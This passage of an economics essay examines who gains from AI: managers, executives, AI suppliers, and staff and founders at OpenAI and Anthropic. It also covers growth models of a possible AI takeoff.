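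Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, used the online résumés of millions of employees to count the layers of hierarchy at more than 3,100 American public companies from 2016 to 2023. They inferred that job B probably ranked above job A if many people moved from A to B and few moved back. The average company had about ten layers. Companies that increased the share of AI jobs in their advertisements tended to lose layers, though the result is only weakly significant. The data mostly predate generative AI, and advertisements for AI specialists are a poor guide to how much other employees use AI.

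However, LeadDev's *Why AI is creating more demand for managers* (2024) describes research by Mireia Gine of IESE and three co-authors, who found that firms adopting AI shift towards more managerial positions. A firm might have fewer management layers and still employ more managers if each layer is wider. Whether a firm adds or cuts managers may also depend on the tool. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* distinguishes tools that help managers supervise more people from tools that help staff manage without supervision. A firm that buys the second type should need fewer managers.

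Farach, who works at Microsoft, models how far teams could grow. Each team member takes up some of a manager's time, and AI reduces the routine part of it. Some decisions still need the manager, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. In an invented example, each member takes up an eighth of the manager's time, so a team has at most eight members. If AI can't reduce that share below a twenty-fifth, the maximum rises towards 25. At that limit, a firm with 200 workers would need eight managers instead of 25. Those eight would earn more, because Farach assumes that a manager receives a fixed share of the team's output, but the other 17 would have to find other work. Farach also shows that pay differences among managers may widen and then narrow if AI saves time for the most skilled managers first.

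The managers who remain may not have an easier job. For *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success*, the sociologist Enriquez (2026) interviewed 50 middle managers over eight months. They described pressure from executives to show that AI was working, and fear of losing their jobs if they couldn't. While many employees hide their use of AI, some of these managers did the work themselves and pretended that an AI tool had written it, when the tool had not produced one usable draft.

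Fifty interviews can't show how common this is, and Enriquez doesn't say how many interviewees had pretended. But where it happens, managers work harder and gain nothing, and executives are misled about the gain. An executive who believes AI has saved a fifth of a team's time may cut the team or raise its targets.

Rank also affects who uses AI. *AI as Positional Tech* (2026) argues that people in the same occupation and firm respond to AI differently because they have different amounts of influence over how the firm adopts it. This makes simple pay comparisons between users and non-users unreliable. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,005 American workers in which people who used AI tools earned more than those who resisted them, probably because managers and other well-paid staff adopt the tools first.

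### Executives' pay and executives' power

Chief executives' pay rose quickly in 2025, and faster than their employees' pay. The three sources in the table cover different companies and use different averages. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO Pay Trends* (2026) uses the research firm Equilar's data on 500 large companies. Fortune (2026) covers about 3,700 public companies. Canadian HR Reporter's *Including Elon Musk, average S&P 500 CEO pay explodes to $340.1 million* gives figures from the AFL-CIO, the American union federation. The Fortune and AFL-CIO pay figures exclude Elon Musk.

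| Companies | Chief executive's pay, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Ratio to the median worker's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilar 500 | $16.9 million (median) | +4.3% | 219 to 1, from 210 |
| About 3,700 public companies | $4.75 million (median) | +13% | 99 to 1, from 92 |
| S&P 500 | $22.8 million (average) | +21% | 312 to 1, from 285 |

None of this shows that AI was the cause. InvestmentNews' *S&P 500 CEO pay hits record $22.8 million* (2026) reports that labour officials behind the AFL-CIO figures blame boards for copying Musk's enormous pay package at Tesla. In the group of 3,700 companies, the rise followed falls in 2022 and 2023. Few boards reward executives for AI directly. *AI in Incentive Plans*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reviewed about 2,500 companies and found 58 that had included AI in executives' incentives. About seven of those used an explicit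 AI measure. Executives could still gain indirectly, through shares that rise with profits or with investors' enthusiasm for AI.

Even large raises for top executives may be a small part of a productivity gain. A chief executive at the Equilar median received about $0.7 million more in 2025. If the company has 10,000 employees who earn $60,000 on average, and AI saves 3% of their time, that time is worth $18 million a year, and the whole raise would equal about 4% of it. Other executives would receive something too, but if staff don't get the gain, owners or customers probably get most of it.

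Wu (2025), in *How Does AI Affect the Pay Gap Within Firms*, gives more direct evidence from companies listed in China. AI was linked to higher pay for executives and slower pay growth for employees, especially in private firms and outside manufacturing. AI that replaced labour slowed employees' pay growth, while AI that helped people do their work raised executives' pay. The study compares executives with average employees, so it doesn't show what happened to middle managers. Ewens and Giroud find that companies with more layers of management pay their chief executives more and have wider pay ratios. If that pattern held over time, a chief executive who removed layers would not necessarily earn more.

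Researchers most lack data on pay by rank before and after a firm adopts AI. Ewens and Giroud explain that the US Census Bureau's linked records of employers and employees include salaries but not a person's role or rank. Their own résumé data include rank but not individual pay. Linking the two would show whether middle managers who keep their jobs after a round of cuts are paid more, and whether executives receive what the firm saves. Until then, claims that "management" captures the gains from AI are based on surveys, models and the pay of the few executives whose companies must publish it.

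Power can also grow while pay falls. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who can get private advice from AI, and so needs the board's advice less and shares less information with it. To encourage the executive to share more, the firm appoints a less independent board, which the executive has less reason to fear. That board monitors less and dismisses fewer chief executives, and since the job is safer, the firm can pay less for it. Boards that use AI themselves reduce the problem but don't remove it. This is only a model, but it shows why executive pay can be a misleading measure of who is in charge, just as a Mrs. Fields shop manager might have kept the same salary after losing every decision about the dough.

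### What the AI suppliers keep

Part of every gain goes to the AI supplier, and how much depends on the price. The company that told its developers to double their output ended up spending $856 a month on AI for each of them. The table shows the effect of different AI prices on the gain from the ten claims handlers, whose extra output was worth $3,000 a week before the AI bill.

| AI bill per employee per month | Firm's weekly bill | Part of the $3,000 gain |
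|---|---|---|
| $20 | $46 | 2% |
| $150 | $346 | 12% |
| $856 | $1,975 | 66% |
| $1,300 | $3,000 | 100% |

The supplier gets almost nothing from an ordinary chatbot subscription, which may be priced below cost. The technologist Shaun Warman estimates that a serious user of a leading model consumes $80 to $150 of computing a month on a $20 subscription (Lichtenberg 2026, *The uncomfortable truth about AI and the American worker*). OpenAI has also acknowledged losing money on the heaviest users of its $200 plan. Warman's estimate would overstate the loss if it is based on the prices suppliers charge businesses, which include a profit. Suppliers may also make money on light users.

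Warman thinks suppliers accept such losses because users' corrections are useful for training, and that this reason will disappear within three to five years as models learn to produce their own training data. After that, he expects the $20 plan to vanish or get much worse, and the best models to require contracts costing at least tens of thousands of dollars a year. In his most extreme scenario, AI companies stop selling access, run law firms and hedge funds themselves, and keep the whole gain.

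If AI prices rose, the extra cost would fall first on whoever held the gain. Owners who had kept the $3,000 would pay out of profit. If all the firms in an industry had passed it on in lower prices, their costs would rise together and customers would lose part of the discount. If the gain had gone into raises, owners would probably pay at first, then try to recover the money in the next pay negotiation. Some firms already seem to be shifting the cost to staff. In a ResumeBuilder.com survey reported by CFO Dive, more than half of 866 business leaders said their companies were trimming pay to fund AI, or planned to. Such surveys are weak evidence, because respondents may call an ordinary pay squeeze an investment in AI.

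Suppliers' bargaining power depends on how easily customers can leave. Ide and Talamàs cite a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which most large companies said they design their software to make switching between AI models easy. As long as several suppliers offer similar models, none of them can charge the claims firm anything close to $1,300 a month per person.

In Ide and Talamàs' model, though, competition keeps the price of AI low only until AI can work alone. Computing power for an AI that can only assist has no other use, so it costs nothing and users keep the whole benefit. Once AI can work alone, the same computing power could be completing tasks elsewhere, and every user has to pay at least what it would earn there. An AI that can solve 85% of problems then costs 0.85 per unit of computing, even with perfect competition between suppliers. Like workers, the owners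 of computing power are paid more when they have a better outside option. The model ignores the cost of training AI, so this income goes to whoever owns the computing power, which may be a cloud company rather than the company that made the AI.

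## Who gains, and who decides, inside the companies that build AI?

The companies that make the leading AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell AI to other firms, and their own researchers use it to write code and run experiments that lead to better AI. A takeoff driven by automated research would therefore begin inside a few of these companies, giving the people who own or control them a head start on everyone else. The researchers are in an unusually strong position for employees, because few people can do the work and rivals are eager to hire them. If they lose their influence as AI takes over more of the research, workers elsewhere will probably lose theirs too.

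### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic reports in its *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September post, reports that Claude led 26% of all research and development work in August. By Anthropic's definition, Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The figure weights tasks by how much working time they would take people, and some of the underlying ratings come from Claude, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

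OpenAI's November post *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measures how often AI agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. The table combines figures from both companies.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents finish alone | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI: tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents complete | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
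| OpenAI: AI use by the median researcher, per day at list prices | $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Anthropic: research and development work that Claude leads | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

The mix of tasks changed over the period, so OpenAI's success rates may have risen partly because researchers learned which tasks to delegate. Success also varies a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

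Progress has sped up much less than activity. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of the increase. The gap between this speedup and the 45-fold increase in code resembles what Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub, where output grew far more than finished software. However, METR did not run a controlled experiment, and outsiders can't check much of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

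People still make the main decisions. In September, OpenAI wrote that its staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system, and that high-level planning made up very little of what agents produced. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November post criticised the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

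### Pay in shares

Employees of these companies have gained a lot. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was giving its roughly 4,000 employees an average of about $1.5 million each in stock that year. That comes to about $6 billion, compared with yearly revenue of around $13 billion. In October 2025, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Rivals have offered far more to a few researchers. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

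Anthropic's employees also sold shares privately before the company went public, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company's shares went on sale in November 2026 at $83 and closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Once any restrictions on selling expire, staff can sell on the public market without depending on the company to arrange a sale.

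The pay formula predicts high pay of this kind for people who are costly to replace and have excellent offers elsewhere. But the labour share can be low even where pay is very high. Anthropic had revenue of $6.6 million per employee at the end of the third quarter, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). If it paid employees an average of $2 million, pay would take about 30% of revenue, compared with 67% in the claims firm before it bought the AI tool.

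Computing takes much of the rest. By one count that Fried reports, Anthropic has promised to spend $637 billion on it over the coming years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Payments to one supplier, Elon Musk's SpaceX, could reach $3.1 billion a month, enough to pay 37,200 people $1 million a year.

Because so much of the pay is in shares, staff gain as owners as well as workers, and other shareholders bear part of the cost as their stakes shrink. Being paid in shares also affects what employees want, since a researcher whose savings are mostly company stock loses money if the company slows down and rivals overtake it, whatever their views on safety.

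### A day's pay and a day's AI

The table compares OpenAI's figures for AI use with three invented salaries, assuming 250 working days a year. Udinmwen reports the $23,000 figure for the heaviest users.

| Yearly pay, including shares | Pay per working day | AI use of $2,400, relative to pay | AI use of $23,000, relative to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $2,000 | 1.2 times | 11.5 times |
| $1 million | $4,000 | 0.6 times | 5.8 times |
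| $2 million | $8,000 | 0.3 times | 2.9 times |

The average OpenAI employee in 2025, with $1.5 million in stock plus a salary, would fall between the last two rows. So a typical researcher probably still costs more than the AI they use, but the heaviest users' AI already costs much more than they do. Median AI use quadrupled between mid-August and October, and Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds a similar pace in the figures he analysed for the research group Epoch AI. Two more doublings would take the median to $9,600 a day, more than the daily pay of a researcher who earns $2 million a year.

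Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, compares AI at these companies to factory machinery that runs several shifts. He estimates that in the summer a heavy user's AI cost the equivalent of about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $7,000 a day, counting weekends because agents can work through them.

These are list prices, and OpenAI's own costs are lower, although it can't sell the computing power that its researchers use.

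The ratio doesn't measure how much the company depends on its staff, since a cheap part can be essential to an expensive machine. A better guide is what would happen if one side were missing. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to its best agents, and the median answer was 40%. On a team of ten, that means six people with agents would be about as useful as ten without, so each of the six would get about 67% more done. At $4,000 a day, the four missing people would save the company $16,000 a day, and agents for the other six would cost $14,400 at the median rate. (The question was hypothetical, and nobody had to give up a colleague.)

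Agents would achieve much less without people, who choose the tasks and step in to save many attempts. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

The company can more easily manage without any one researcher because someone else can use that person's computing power. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons in August, researchers increased their use of other models, which offset about 85% of the drop within a week. When one researcher leaves, the company loses that person's judgment, but its computing power, which is its most expensive resource, stays in use. If most of the researchers left together, few people would remain to use it.

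### Who has the votes

Anthropic's share structure largely separates the right to income from the right to decide. The table describes the five classes of stock in its filing.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
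| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic set up the trust, a group of people with no financial interest in the company, to make sure that the business serves its public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, whose appointment Anthropic announced this year. The trust can change most of the board, and the board can replace the chief executive. The founders, through their share, elect the other directors and decide almost everything else that comes to a general vote.

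No combination of public shareholders can outvote the seven founders who will control Anthropic, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and that they would keep control after doing so. Their control ends only when fewer than three of them have been in the holding company for 90 days. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still considers a co-founder, is not one of the seven, according to Dina (2026) in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

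Employees have a small but possibly important role. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, employees could support the founders against the trust but could not block the founders on ordinary matters. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and the trust to take over only once enough of them leave.

OpenAI has had a different structure since a reorganisation in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the business and can remove them at any time. At the reorganisation the Foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees the remaining 47%. OpenAI has since raised more money, which changes these percentages but not the Foundation's right to appoint directors. The attorneys general of California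 and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, negotiated conditions before allowing the change, including that a safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model. Almost the same people sat on both boards when the new structure took effect, so the Foundation may not be much of an independent check on the business. The arrangement could change again if OpenAI goes public, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects next year.

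### Five days in November 2023

Before the reorganisation, OpenAI's nonprofit board had even more formal power over the business. It used that power once, on Friday 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors behind the decision were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day. Three senior researchers quit within hours. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but neither it nor any other investor had a seat on the board.

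Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. The talks failed on Sunday night, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday, employees published a letter to the board saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had assured them that it had a job for every OpenAI employee. The signers also accused directors of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. About 500 people signed at first, and eventually more than 700 of about 770 employees did. Sutskever signed too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

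Late on Tuesday, Altman and the board agreed that he would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm reviewed his dismissal.

The employees won because they threatened to leave together and could easily have done so. Microsoft had the computing power to run their work, a licence to OpenAI's technology and a reason to want them, so they could have moved to jobs nearly as good as the ones they had. OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. Employees later told Business Insider that few of them had wanted to work for Microsoft, so the letter may have been partly a bluff, but the board would have risked the company by testing it.

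Staff had a financial stake in the dispute because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and Altman's dismissal put it at risk. Many also trusted him and thought the directors had explained their decision badly. Staff used their leverage to defeat the board, the only body with the legal authority to remove the chief executive. Powerful staff can therefore make it harder for a board to hold a leader to account, as well as harder for a leader to ignore employees.

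### Leaving, and staying to object

The threat of losing shares can also keep employees quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster, had refused to sign when he left, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal led to a change in policy, but only after the press reported it. Altman then apologised, and OpenAI dropped the condition and released former employees from the promise.

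The disputes of 2026 have mostly been about whether the companies are moving too fast. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In its newsletter that month, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, described a surge in public attention to the risks. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

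On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, took the argument further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging staff who care about safety to leave. The companies would lose skilled people, but those who left would give up any say over what happens inside. If only the most worried employees left, the remaining staff would on average be less inclined to object. If most of the staff left, the companies would face the threat that worked at OpenAI in 2023, when Microsoft offered to hire its employees, but no company is offering to hire everyone who wants AI to slow down.

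Many people with these worries have evidently stayed. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. These responses are the clearest signs that staff concerns may affect decisions, though neither company promised a specific delay.

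Senior people face limits too. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the three researchers who resigned on the night of Altman's dismissal. In September, as Kahn (2026) describes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, while OpenAI published its account of how AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued for slowing frontier development. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a statement that the company won't slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI comes to do much of the work of improving AI. If he is right, even a majority of staff who wanted to slow one company down would have to persuade the founders that the others would slow down as well.

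### When staff are needed less

Staff had so much power in 2023 because the company could not operate without them. A company whose agents did most of the research could let objectors leave. Suppose 70% of a company's researchers walk out and the rest keep working. If agents can do none of the work without the people who left, output falls to 30% of what it was. If agents can do 26% of it, output falls to 48%, because the remaining staff cover 30% of the other 74%. If agents can do 90%, output falls only to 93%.

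The middle figure uses Anthropic's 26%, which probably overstates what Claude could do after a walkout because it includes work that people supervise. The last figure would be too high if work that only people can do delayed the rest, as it did for the developers on GitHub.

The remaining researchers might also gain individually while staff as a whole lose influence. Someone who directs $23,000 worth of AI a day is very valuable to the company. A few dozen such people could organise a protest more easily than 700, but they would also own a lot of shares and might have the most to lose from protesting.

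Other groups can restrain these companies even if staff can't. Computing suppliers are probably the most important. Either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel their computing deal with 90 days' notice, so a supplier with no vote could put Anthropic in difficulty within months. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and compete with it, and nearly half of its sales in the first half of 2026 went through their online marketplaces. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers Anthropic loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, yet its offer to hire Sam Altman and OpenAI's staff decided the dispute over his firing.

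Governments have direct legal power over AI companies. The attorneys general won concessions from OpenAI. But a government can also use this power to remove a company's own limits on how others use its AI. The US Defense Department tried to do this in early 2026, when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A court ruled against the designation in August (*Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026).

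Outside evaluators have access only on the company's terms. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, and Mowshowitz expects it to do so, but the company could still remove information from METR's published assessment.

Investors have little voting power at Anthropic, but they can decline to provide more money. The company raised about $117 billion in November, according to Zinner, on top of more than $134 billion in cash and similar assets. The total of about $251 billion is 39% of the $637 billion it has promised for computing. The rest has to come from customers and future investors. Many customers pay by usage and have made no long-term commitment, while Anthropic owes minimum payments for computing whether or not it uses the capacity.

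## Does the split say how fast a takeoff would go?

The division of AI's gains could affect how fast AI improves, because AI companies depend on customers and investors to pay for computing. Owners who keep the gains might spend them on more computing power, which would speed up a takeoff. It would slow down if workers who expect to get nothing resisted the technology, as they might. The split could also be a warning sign of a takeoff, because when machines can easily replace people, labour's share of income tends to fall as machines multiply, and the economy can grow much faster.

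### Four times as much capital

Economists often describe an economy with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, a formula that combines capital and labour:

Y = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is the weight of capital and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If K and L are both 1 and a is 0.4, output is 1, and workers in a competitive economy receive 60% of it.

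Suppose effective capital per worker rises fourfold, either because each worker has four times as many machines or because each machine does four times as much. If the elasticity is 2, ρ is 0.5 and capital's term in the formula doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Labour's term stays at 0.6, so its share falls to 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or 43%. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1. Capital's term shrinks to 0.1, and labour's share rises to 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or 86%. The table also shows what happens when effective capital rises a hundredfold.

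| Elasticity | Effective capital per worker | Output per worker | Labour share | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | 1.00 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.43 | 86% | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.66 | 99% | 1.64 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.96 | 43% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 100 | 21.16 | 13% | 2.76 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output per worker can never pass 1.67, no matter how many machines are added, because each machine still needs people. An extra machine soon adds almost nothing, so nobody has a reason to build it. With an elasticity of 2, an extra unit of capital adds 0.4 to output at the start and never less than 0.16. Owners can keep reinvesting that output, so the economy can keep growing without more people. If the machines also improve every year, each round of investment adds more output than the last, and growth speeds up. Pay rises in both cases, but workers eventually earn more with an elasticity of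 2, even though they receive only 13% of the income.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, turned this reasoning into a set of tests for the United States. He defines a singularity as the point at which the economy grows by more than 20% a year. In his simulation, the number of workers is constant, computers and software improve by 10% a year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then rises sharply after about 70 years, passing 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%.

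The table compares his results with those in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a regularly updated set of 12 indicators that builds on the version he published in 2021. The Stanford ratings date from July.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous, since estimates are close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to measure |
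| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but 80% is likely only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises relative to output | Negative | Dropped, since the ratio could move either way |
| Computers and software become a larger part of capital | Positive, but more than a century away | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
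| Official statistics miss a lot of productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Stanford's researchers see no decisive evidence that the economy is being transformed. Their "strong evidence" for the capital share is also weaker than it sounds, because they compare recent figures with what they would expect if the share had stayed at its 2010 level. A slow rise that began long before modern AI would therefore count as strong evidence just by continuing, and they say the capital share has continued its historical trend.

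One indicator they added measures the process in the CES example more directly. It estimates how much of each dollar customers spend on electronics ends up with owners of capital anywhere in the supply chain. If that share reached 100%, machines would be making machines without any paid human work. The share has been flat or falling slightly.

Even productivity growth, which should be the clearest sign of a takeoff, can mislead. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that output per hour also rises when firms shed surplus staff after a downturn. Through 2025, output grew at about its 2013–2019 pace while firms added far fewer hours of work. Growth in capital also slowed, which is hard to reconcile with firms replacing people with machines on a large scale.

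### Other reasons for a falling labour share

Nordhaus can't observe how much an extra unit of capital adds to output, so he uses capital's share of income. The two are equal only if firms face strong competition. In the claims firm, the labour share falls from 83% to 67% when the owners keep the whole gain. They might keep it because rivals can't undercut them or because the staff have nowhere else to go, and neither reason depends on how easily AI could replace the staff in future. Autor and Kausik list technology, globalisation, weaker unions, demographic change and the growth of dominant firms among the leading explanations for the long fall in the labour share. Market power can raise owners' share while slowing growth, because a firm with few rivals often earns more by producing less.

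Technology can also lower the labour share when the elasticity is below 1. Autor and Kausik estimate the elasticity at 0.92 for the United States and about 0.72 for a group of eleven other rich countries, and cite published values from 0.5 to 1.5. But in the official series they use, the American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. In their model, automation gives machines a larger part of the work, which raises a in the formula above and lowers labour's share whatever the elasticity is.

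Even the size of the recent fall is in dispute. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken argues that a falling labour share would be a sure sign that companies are adopting AI agents, because agents can replace some workers almost perfectly and are quickly getting cheaper. But he finds no fall between ChatGPT's release and early 2026 once he corrects for customs duties. Duties count towards the value of output but go to the government, so they reduce the measured shares of both workers and owners. Suppose producers have 100 to divide and pay workers 61. If new duties add 2 to the total, the official labour share drops from 61% to 59.8%, though producers and workers split the money as before. Prakken's data end before the record lows of the second and third quarters, so they don't show whether duties explain those lows too.

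### The race between machines and money

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that growth can explode even when the elasticity is low. They break all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. As computers improve, machines become able to do harder tasks, and may eventually be able to do everything people can, which the paper calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). The elasticity between tasks is only 0.5, so a shortage of any kind of work holds back the rest.

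Pay depends on a race between automation and investment. Each automated task needs machines to do it, and until owners have built enough of them, some people have to compete with machines for the same tasks. Workers remain scarce only if

capital per worker > automated share of tasks ÷ remaining share

where one unit of capital can do as much as one worker. When machines can do 80% of tasks, workers need 4 units of capital each to stay scarce, and at 99% they need 99. Below that level, pay falls to what a machine earns. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula and starting values, with capital either unchanged or three times as large.

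| Tasks that machines can do | Pay, capital unchanged | Pay, capital tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (the start) | 1.40 | 2.36 |
| 70% | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 2.68 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

More capital raises pay a great deal until machines can do everything, and then it makes no difference to pay at all.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and some tasks are always too hard for them, output and pay both grow by about 2% a year, much as they have in the past. If machines can do every task within 20 years, pay rises slightly and then collapses before automation is complete, while growth settles at 18% a year. If that takes only five years, pay collapses after about three. In the last scenario, a burst of automation is followed by a long slowdown because the remaining tasks are harder to automate. Pay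 collapses at first, then starts to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

They also calculate how much of its output an economy must invest, on top of replacing worn-out machines, to keep pay from falling. At their starting values, the 20-year path requires about 4% and the five-year path about 16%. If machines could already do 80% of tasks and capital had not grown, the figures would be 20% and 78%. No economy could easily invest 78% of its output, so in a fast takeoff pay would probably fall for a while even if some human work remained essential.

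These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a later working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), notes that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, also questions the gentler scenarios because Korinek and Suh treat the pace of automation as given. If people earn high wages for the tasks machines can't do, companies have a strong reason to automate those tasks next.

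### Would owners buy more computers?

Korinek and Suh's model can't show whether it matters who receives the gains, because a single typical household receives both the wages and the profits. In practice, owners usually save a larger part of their income than workers do. If owners would save 40% of an extra $1,000 and workers would save 10%, investment is $300 higher when the owners get the money. Allen thinks Britain's industrialists used savings from their profits to pay for the investment that eventually raised wages.

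Much of that $300 would never reach an AI company, since the owners of a claims firm might buy houses or government bonds. The share that AI suppliers keep would help a takeoff more directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an economic feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue buys more computing power, and that leads to better AI. The suppliers' share seems small at present. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much money they would need to give up chatbots for a while, and the total value to users was well above the companies' revenues.

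AI companies don't depend on their current share of the gains, because most of the money they spend comes from investors, who care about what the companies will keep in future. If investors came to expect competition to force AI prices down to cost and leave the gains to customers, they would have less reason to pay for the next generation of computers. So the speed of a takeoff probably depends more on the expected split, which nobody can observe directly, than on the current one.

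### Would people still pay for people?

If machines could do all work, they could also build more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review many models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find that full automation of production would reliably raise growth a great deal and lower the labour share. The usual reasoning is that machines would do everything people do and greatly outnumber them, so the owners of the machines would receive most of the income.

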